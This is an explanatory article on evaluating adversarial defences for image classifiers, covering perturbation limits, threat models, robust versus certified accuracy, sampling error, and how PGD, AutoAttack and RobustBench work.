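# Evaluating and certifying adversarial defences in image classifiers

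## What adversarial images and defences against them are

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, while a person still sees the original content. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They produced such a picture for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Many defences followed. The maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, say there are more than 3,000 papers on the topic and that it is still unclear which approaches work and which only make classifiers seem more robust than they are.

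### How a small change produces a wrong label

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files commonly store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes these values through layers of multiplications, sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights. The network produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is its answer.

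Training uses a loss, a number that is low when the correct label's score is well above the others and high when it is not. The training program computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. The same calculation can be applied to the image. The resulting gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss.

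Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why a barely visible change can be enough to fool a classifier. In the simplest classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the n pixel values. If every value with a positive weight rises by a small amount ε, and every value with a negative weight falls by ε, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The change in score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. With 3,072 values, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the score shifts by about 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift it by about 0.09.

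The experiments bear out the contrast between random and chosen changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Chosen changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread brought accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues turned their arithmetic into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which replaces the image x by

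x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The explanation is less certain for models other than weighted sums, because it assumes that a network behaves almost like a weighted sum close to a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found markedly more nonlinearity along the attack's direction than along a random one, which counts against the explanation as first stated. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, with randomly drawn weights. They proved that a single gradient step very probably flips the answer, and that for typical inputs the step needs to be only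 on the order of the image's length (as a vector) divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For 3,072 values, that is about 2% of the length, up to a constant factor. The theorem covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth nonlinear functions, so it shows that the weakness can arise without any fault in the training data, but it does not establish how vulnerable a particular trained network is.

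### Measuring the change, and the attacker

A test needs a rule for what counts as a small change. The usual rule sets a perturbation limit, ε, on the difference between the altered image and the original, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

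The most common limit for 32×32 images is ℓ∞ = 8/255, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 stored values at once, each by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. If every value changes by the full amount, the ℓ2 size of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Another common limit for these images is ℓ2 = 0.5, which lets an attacker change every value by about 2.3/255, or a single value by half its range. The two limits therefore allow different sets of images. A defence that holds against every ℓ2 change up to 1.74 also holds against every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255, but a defence that holds only up to ℓ2 = 0.5 may not.

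These limits are a convention. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the norm-based setting highly limited and a poor match for real threats. The paper defends using this setting because it is exact enough to test, and because a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Most of the literature uses two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten everyday categories, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, and perturbations to them are usually limited to ℓ∞ = 4/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a subset because attacking images of that size takes a lot of computing. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of robust classifiers on 1,000 randomly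 drawn validation images. With a sample of that size, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so a one-point difference between two defences means little.

The rule also covers what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, its weights and a full description of the defence, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access and may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial examples built on one network often fool another, even one trained on entirely different images. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute model, build adversarial images against it, and use them on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing as the norm, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure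 when everything except a replaceable key is public. A defence may keep secret the fresh random numbers it draws for each image, but its designers should assume that the attacker knows how it draws them.

### Families of defence

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

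minimise over the weights θ the average, over training images x with labels y, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the limit.

L is the loss. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the worst permitted change to the image, and the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer uses the worst change that an attack can find. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted range, moves the image back to the nearest point inside it. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven such steps per image, had a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The gap has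 persisted in later work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is RobustBench's standard test.

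Purification cleans the image before it reaches the classifier, which is left unchanged. The purifier is usually a generative model that has learned what natural images look like and is meant to redraw the image without the attacker's changes. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds some noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise step by step. The purifier needs no knowledge of the attack and works with an existing classifier without retraining. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 points above adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10. They also described a difficulty that makes such figures hard to trust. A white-box attacker needs gradients through the whole cleaning process, but the memory needed to calculate them directly grows with every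 denoising step. Testers of earlier purifiers had avoided this problem by using black-box attacks or approximate gradients.

Detection defences try to reject altered pictures rather than label them correctly. Their record is poor. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that anyone with a detector robust up to a distance ε could build from it a classifier robust up to ε/2. Given a suspicious picture, this classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search will find something, because the clean original lies within ε/2. Whatever it finds lies within ε of the original,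 where a robust detector accepts only pictures that carry the right label. The search would take far too long to run, but the argument can be used to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, Tramèr found that the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, which is a strong reason to doubt the claims.

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If the majority is large enough, a theorem gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter that label. The guarantee is usually in the ℓ2 norm and holds with a stated high probability. *Certifying Adapters* (2024) reports that one such defence certifies 80.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, 67.1% at 0.5, 49.7% at 0.75 and 37.7% at 1.0. By the conversion above, a radius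 of 1.0 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 4.6/255, so these percentages are not directly comparable with results at 8/255.

### Upper and lower bounds

Smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, which the other families of defence generally lack, so their results have to be interpreted differently. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds, which no list of failed attacks can do. An attack may fail because the image has no adversarial example within the limit, or because the attack searched badly. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes checking for bad searching by running the same attack on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the defence to see whether it succeeds there.

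Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, it was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. It was 64.2% when the attacker ran seven steps on an independently trained copy and used the resulting images against the original network. The network and the limit on changes to the images were the same throughout, and only the attacker's effort and access varied. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that would survive every permitted change.

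Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change within the stated radius alters the answer. A correctly classified image without a certificate may still be safe, because the method of proof may have been too weak to show it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within that radius.

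In a hypothetical example, a tester runs a defence on 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The defence labels 880 of the unaltered images correctly (88% clean accuracy), 610 keep their correct label under attack (61% robust accuracy), and a verification program proves 340 safe (34% certified accuracy). The true robustness on these images is between 34% and 61%, because 270 images survived the attack but were not proved safe. Testers could narrow this range with a better attack, which might lower the 61%, or a better proof, which might raise the 34%. If an attack ever succeeded on one of the 340 images, the proof or the program would contain an error.

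A second attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy even if it succeeds on fewer images than the first. Suppose the first attack leaves 610 of 1,000 images correctly classified and the second leaves 640, but the second succeeds on 50 of those 610. Only 560 images then survive both attacks, which lowers the bound from 61% to 56%. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues for counting image by image, because reporting only the most successful attack can understate the true error rate by a margin that approaches 100% as the number of attacks grows.

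The size of the gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports all three figures for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
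| Training aimed at certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The bounds place the robust accuracy of the network trained for certification within a range of less than one percentage point, while that of the adversarially trained network could be almost anywhere below 42%. The second network's lower bound is zero because the verification program failed to prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds, which does not show that the network is defenceless. The adversarially trained network has twenty points more clean accuracy and perhaps more robustness, but a buyer would know much less precisely how robust it is.

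Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that certificates and reported robust accuracies are also refuted in different ways. One counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate. One more adversarial example does not refute a reported robust accuracy of 61%, because that figure already means that 39% of the images end up with a wrong label. To refute it, a tester has to run a better attack over the whole test set, under the same limit, and get a clearly lower accuracy.

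## Stating the claim to be tested

Nobody can test the claim that a classifier is "robust to attacks" without knowing which attacks count. A defender can dismiss any successful attack by replying that the attacker changed too much or knew too much. If any change is allowed, the claim is trivial to refute, because an attacker can replace the whole image. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Testers must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defender claims robustness to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, a successful attack that stays within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 but exceeds the ℓ2 limit does not refute that claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

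### Goal, permitted change and effort

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these conditions as C(x′) ≠ y and C(x′) = y\*, where C is the classifier, x′ the altered image, y the true label and y\* the chosen one. Untargeted attacks can succeed far more often. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built adversarial images on one ordinary ImageNet classifier and tried them on three others, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The best of seven attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time on average when any wrong label counted, and 0.3% when it had to produce a chosen label. A general claim of robustness should therefore cover untargeted attacks. Narrower goals suit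 systems in which only one kind of error does harm, such as malware detectors, where the harmful error is passing a malicious program as harmless.

Besides giving a norm and a size limit for the permitted change, the claim has to state whether the limit applies before or after the image is resized, because ImageNet photographs come in many sizes and most systems shrink them to 224×224 pixels before classifying them. It also has to state whether the altered image must be an ordinary file with whole pixel values from 0 to 255. Attack programs calculate in fractions, and saving the picture rounds these values, which can undo part of a finely tuned change.

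The threat model can limit an attacker's queries, but a sound claim should not limit the attacker's computing time. The operator of an online service can enforce a query limit by blocking an account, whereas an attacker can buy more computing time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computing effort among an attacker's capabilities, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The claim should instead state the minimum computing effort the tester will use. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, measures that effort in forward and backward passes through the network, which exposes attacks that gain an advantage from hidden restarts or parameter searches.

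If a defence draws new random numbers for each submission, the same adversarial image may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so the claim must state how many attempts the attacker gets. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) contrasts a login system, which can block a user after about ten attempts, with a spam or phishing filter that keeps no record of earlier submissions and so allows unlimited retries.

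### What the attacker knows

A defender might hope to keep the architecture, weights, training method, training data and test-time random numbers secret. *Obfuscated Gradients* holds that any convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training method and the ability to submit queries. The usual white-box standard is stricter. It follows the principle Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

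The principle allows secrets that meet two conditions given by Carlini and colleagues. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each image meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Model weights do not easily meet the first, because replacing them means training a new model.

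Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much it helps a defender to hide whether the deployed classifier is defended. In their game, the attacker builds adversarial images on a substitute model, which can also be defended or undefended. They compared the classifier's error rate when the attacker knows the defender's choice with its error rate when the attacker has to guess, for nine attacks on two datasets. Knowing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also pick the best attack, knowing the choice made no difference on CIFAR-10 and added 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. Their results support this, but the harm is small because a sensible defender nearly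 always deploys the defended model, so the attacker can guess the choice. The experiment does not measure the value of hiding the weights, which can be much larger.

### When a black-box claim is legitimate

A defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold. A black-box claim is legitimate if it states that attackers lack the weights and this is true in practice, as with a model that runs only on its owner's servers. The claim no longer holds if the weights leak. It should also list what the attacker has, including the training data, the number of queries, and whether the service returns scores or only labels. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) found that popular evaluations of transfer attacks, which build images on a substitute model, rest on an assumption that violates the black-box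 setting.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) showed how much easier a black-box test is to pass. They ran 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 4/255. The best attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50, a standard network design. The adversarially trained models below resisted the attacks far better. Square, the strongest black-box attack, uses only queries, trying random square-shaped changes and keeping those that help.

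| Defended model | AutoAttack (white-box) | Square | Best other black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

These are attack success rates, and subtracting them from 100% does not give robust accuracy. AutoAttack succeeds on 26% of images against Swin-L, but the model's robust accuracy is about 59.6%, because robust accuracy also counts as errors the photographs that the model mislabels without an attack. Anyone stating a claim therefore has to name the measure it uses.

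The lowest figures are partly due to a poor choice of substitute model. Most of the attacks had used ordinary models to build their images. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained substitutes, success rates against robust targets rose by about 6.5 percentage points on average, and the success rate of one attack, BASES, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against Swin-L. They also found that the ranking of one defence, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, depended on the threat model. It came second on RobustBench's white-box ranking, but seven of the black-box attacks succeeded more often against it than against models with plain adversarial training.

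Later work confirms that the choice of substitute matters. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues found that the most damaging transfer attack lowered defended models' accuracy by 4.61 points when the substitute was undefended and by 17.19 points when it was defended. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a much larger effect on ImageNet. Robust targets were 48.09% accurate on images built on ordinary models and less than 26.58% accurate on images built on robust ones. But that experiment allowed changes of 16/255, and Wang and colleagues warn that changes of this size can lower accuracy just by damaging the picture. At 4/255, they found that plain PGD transferred between robust classifiers only 1.4% to 13.6% of the time.

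Purifiers did much worse in the same study. A PGD attack that ignored the purifier fooled a classifier protected by DiffPure 6.0% of the time, barely above its 4.8% error rate on unaltered images. When Wang and colleagues built the attack through a different, simpler diffusion purifier, it succeeded 63.6% of the time without querying the target. The rate ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% across eight purifiers. The attacker had the exact classifier behind the purifier, so success could be lower if the classifier were also secret. But access to the classifier was not enough by itself, since attacks built through a simple averaging filter fooled the DiffPure system only 7.4% of the time. Keeping the choice of purifier secret therefore gives little protection once an attacker can obtain a similar one.

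### What to freeze and publish

A claim applies to one system, so a tester needs that exact system. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to release their source code and the trained weights that produced the published results, with a one-line script that runs the complete defence on an image. They note that the researchers who broke a group of published defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. The release should also specify the preprocessing (resizing, cropping and scaling of pixel values), because a different crop gives the classifier a different image.

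The attack code matters just as much. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of any tested attack across a range of perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A defender who used the second library could report high robustness in good faith. Versions of supporting libraries belong in the release too. Kassis and colleagues traced one fault in attacks on diffusion purifiers to a common library that rounds the time steps of the denoising process.

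Random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator, let others repeat a run exactly. The final score should still use fresh random draws, because an attack's changes may be fitted to the draws used to create them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers for AI agents that read web pages, rescored three defences with 32 fresh draws and found that robust accuracy stayed within 2.6 points.

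The defender should also fix the list of test images before anyone runs an attack, because a list chosen afterwards can favour images on which the attacks happened to fail. Djilani and colleagues used the same ImageNet image identifiers as RobustBench. Publishing the outcome for each image, as well as the average, lets later testers combine attacks and compare defences image by image.

### How many images a test needs

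A list of test images is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a tester draws n images at random and a share p survives the attack, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 48.05% for DiffPure on 256 images, meaning the defended classifier labelled 123 of them correctly under attack. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4805 × 0.5195/256), or 6.1 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a robust accuracy of about 42% to 54% on images of the same kind. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Near 50% accuracy, the margin is about 12 points with 64 images and 1 point with 10,000.

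The margin accounts only for sampling error, not for the quality of the attack. Earlier testers had reported 62.11% for the same purifier, and Kassis and colleagues lowered that figure by 14 points, more than twice the margin, mainly by calculating the gradients correctly.

Testers use small samples because attacks on purifiers are slow. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports attacking 16 images a day on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 256 images take 16 days and 1,000 take two months. Faster attacks exist. Wang and colleagues needed 2.3 minutes per image because they calculated gradients through a purifier with only three denoising steps. Testers still use small samples, however. *TARO* (2026) tests a new purifier against one demanding attack on 64 images and averages the results over three trials. If the trials share the same images, averaging reduces the noise from the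 purifier's random draws but not the 12-point margin of error from the choice of images.

Comparing two defences is harder still if each faces its own set of images. With 256 images each and accuracies near 50%, the margin on the difference is about 8.7 points. Testing both on the same images can shrink it, because images that both defences survive, or both fail, tell the tester nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of images that only the first defence survives and c the number that only the second survives. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its margin is approximately

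1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the first defence survives on 133 of 256 images and the second on 123, a difference of 3.9 points. If only the first survives on b = 14 images and only the second on c = 4, the margin is 3.2 points, and the first defence is probably better. If b = 60 and c = 50, the margin is 8.0 points, and the test cannot show which is better. Pairing helps when the two defences fail on mostly the same images, as two versions of one design often do.

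Pairing does not make a very small difference significant or an estimate from a tiny sample precise. Kassis and colleagues found that two attacks on DiffPure differed by 1.17 points, or three images out of 256, and called the gap statistically insignificant. Even if the attacks disagreed on only those three images, two equally strong attacks would produce a split that lopsided one time in four. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* compared a shorter and a longer attack on the same 20 web pages. The longer attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by 15 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 30.

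### An example claim

A hypothetical company that puts a diffusion purifier in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier could state its claim as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | One purifier and one classifier, with public code, weights, preprocessing and library versions, all frozen before the test |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label |
| Permitted change | ℓ∞ of at most 8/255 on the 32×32 image before purification; whole pixel values from 0 to 255 |
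| Knowledge | Everything except the random numbers that the purifier draws for each submission; the attacker knows how it draws them |
| Queries | Unlimited on the attacker's own copy of the system |
| Attempts | Ten submissions of each finished image to the real system; one wrong label counts as success |
| Computing | No ceiling for the attacker; the tester spends at least 100 gradient steps per image, each averaged over 32 runs of the purifier |
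| Test images | 1,000 images drawn at random from the CIFAR-10 test set and listed in advance; public results and seeds for each image |
| Claimed performance | Clean accuracy of at least 88% and robust accuracy of at least 55% on images of this kind |
| Refutation of the robustness claim | An attack within these rules after which 519 or fewer of the 1,000 images keep their correct label |

The threshold is 519 rather than 549 to allow for sampling error. If the true figure were 55%, a random draw of 1,000 images would give 519 or fewer survivors only about one time in forty. A count between 520 and 549 would be below 55% on the listed images but would not refute the claim about images of this kind. A count of 600 would not refute the claim either, though a better attack could still do so later.

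## Running the standard attacks

Once the claim is written down, most testers start by attacking with PGD because it takes little compute, often works well, and is the basis for stronger tests.

### One step of PGD

PGD repeats a single update. For an ℓ∞ limit, it is

x_(k+1) = P( x_k + η · sign(gradient of the loss at x_k) ).

Here x_k is the image after k steps, η is the step size, and P projects an image to the nearest permitted one. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method. With an ℓ2 limit, the attack moves along the gradient itself, and P shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

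The table shows one step for three pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 4.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 252 | 60 |
| Permitted range | 92 to 108 | 244 to 255 | 52 to 68 |
| Image before this step | 106 | 254 | 57 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.3 | 0.02 | −1.1 |
| After the step | 110 | 258 | 53 |
| After the projection | 108 | 255 | 53 |

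The projection cuts the first value to 108 because of the perturbation limit and the second to 255 because no pixel value can be higher. The third is within its range and stays at 53.

### Step size, iterations, restarts and loss

The step size has to suit the number of steps. With a limit of 8/255, ten steps of 0.5/255 change a pixel value by at most 5/255, so the attack never reaches the edge of the permitted range. A step of 16/255 can move a value from one end of that range to the other, so the attack may repeatedly skip over a small region of inputs that the classifier mislabels.

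More iterations do not make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes. The loss tended to level off early, at values below those their own self-adjusting attack reached. Surviving 1,000 steps of PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the step size was well chosen.

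A restart runs the attack again from a random point within the limit, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Restarts can only lower the measured robust accuracy, but each takes about as much computation as the first run. Qin and colleagues tested their own CIFAR-10 network with 180 restarts of 200 steps, up to 36,000 steps per image, and measured a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack later gave 52.84% with far less computation.

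The choice of loss can matter more than any of these settings. Most attacks use cross-entropy,

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j),

where z_j is the network's score for label j, y is the correct label and p_y is the probability the network assigns to it. As p_y approaches 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero. Suppose three labels score 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. Then p_y is about 0.87 and the gradient is usable. If the defender multiplies every score by 100, the network still gives the same answer to every image. But the probabilities of the wrong labels fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD stops moving although the network is no more robust than before.

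Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this problem ("logits" are the raw scores):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. DLR is positive when the network gives a wrong label. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, switching the self-adjusting attack from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. Replacing the best fixed-step PGD with the self-adjusting attack lowered the average by only 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 points with DLR.

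### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack fixes all these settings in advance, so a tester supplies only the model, the images and the limit. Croce and Hein introduced it in the same paper.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, or 16/255 when the perturbation limit ε is 8/255, and each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. For example, if the loss rose in only 15 of the first 22 steps, the step size drops from 16/255 to 8/255. After each halving, APGD resumes from the best image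 found so far. The long early intervals let it explore the permitted range, and the short later ones let it refine the result.

The first APGD version uses cross-entropy and accepts any wrong label. The second uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one chosen label, and tries in turn the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each image, so the attack tries them all. Targeting one label gives each run a clear direction. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories) and ImageNet, the targeted form lowered robust accuracy further than the untargeted form, by up to 12.5 points.

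The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The attack succeeds if that change is within the limit. FAB treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as locally flat and moves the image towards it. It also tries nine targets, because the untargeted form needs a gradient for every label at every step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 categories. The fourth attack, Square, is the random search described earlier. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it.

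The attacks run one after another, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, because a single success proves an adversarial example exists within the limit. Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 defences show why one attack is not enough. The figures are accuracies in percent, with a limit of 8/255 or very close to it.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Designers' own figure |
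|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

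Cross-entropy nearly fails against the level-set defence because that network's scores are so large that almost every entry of the gradient is zero. Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, and ordinary PGD then gave a much more accurate result. FAB breaks no images under k-Winners-Take-All, and Square leaves 71% of images correctly classified on a network that the APGD attacks break almost completely. Against Bilateral Adversarial Training, the four attacks together bring robust accuracy 1.8 points lower than the best single attack does, because they succeed on different images. For all but one of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded ten points.

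AutoAttack's targeted attacks use most of its gradient computation because they aim at nine labels in turn. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports attack times on an H100 graphics processor. The smaller CIFAR-10 network was a WideResNet-28-10, which is 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design. On this network, untargeted APGD with cross-entropy took 272 seconds and left a robust accuracy of 70.28%, while targeted APGD took 1,938 seconds and left 67.29%. On a WideResNet-70-16, the times were 23 minutes and 2 hours 45 minutes. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's hybrid attack, which starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR, left 67.44% on the smaller network after 275 seconds and stayed within 0.7 points of the targeted attack on all 12 networks tested. It is therefore a good screening test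 during development, before a full AutoAttack run for the final score.

Shortened versions of AutoAttack should be labelled as shortened. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB, uses a quarter of the test images and cuts the steps from 100 to 40. It reports scores about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same models. Comparisons between the paper's own models are still fair, but its scores should not be compared with those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

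### What RobustBench admits and how it checks entries

A fixed test such as AutoAttack is reliable only for certain kinds of model, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets three conditions for entry to its leaderboard. The classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time it processes the same image, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying.

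The second condition excludes randomized defences. Their answers can change from run to run, so robust accuracy needs a new definition before anyone can measure it. Randomness also makes gradients noisy, so Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to such defences by averaging 20 gradients at each step, a form of EOT. They left out FAB because the adversarial images it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight variation in the classifier can undo the attack. The adapted version cut one randomized defence's robust accuracy from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. But Croce and colleagues warn that averaging is not always sufficient, and they kept randomized defences off the leaderboard, so DiffPure does not qualify.

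Defences that optimize at test time solve a small optimization problem for each image before classifying it. An attacker needs gradients through that whole procedure, which are very hard or computationally demanding to obtain, and testers usually have to design special losses for each such defence. RobustBench excludes defences like these because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardized. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore no evidence that it is weak, and the top entry is the best only among the kinds of defence that qualify.

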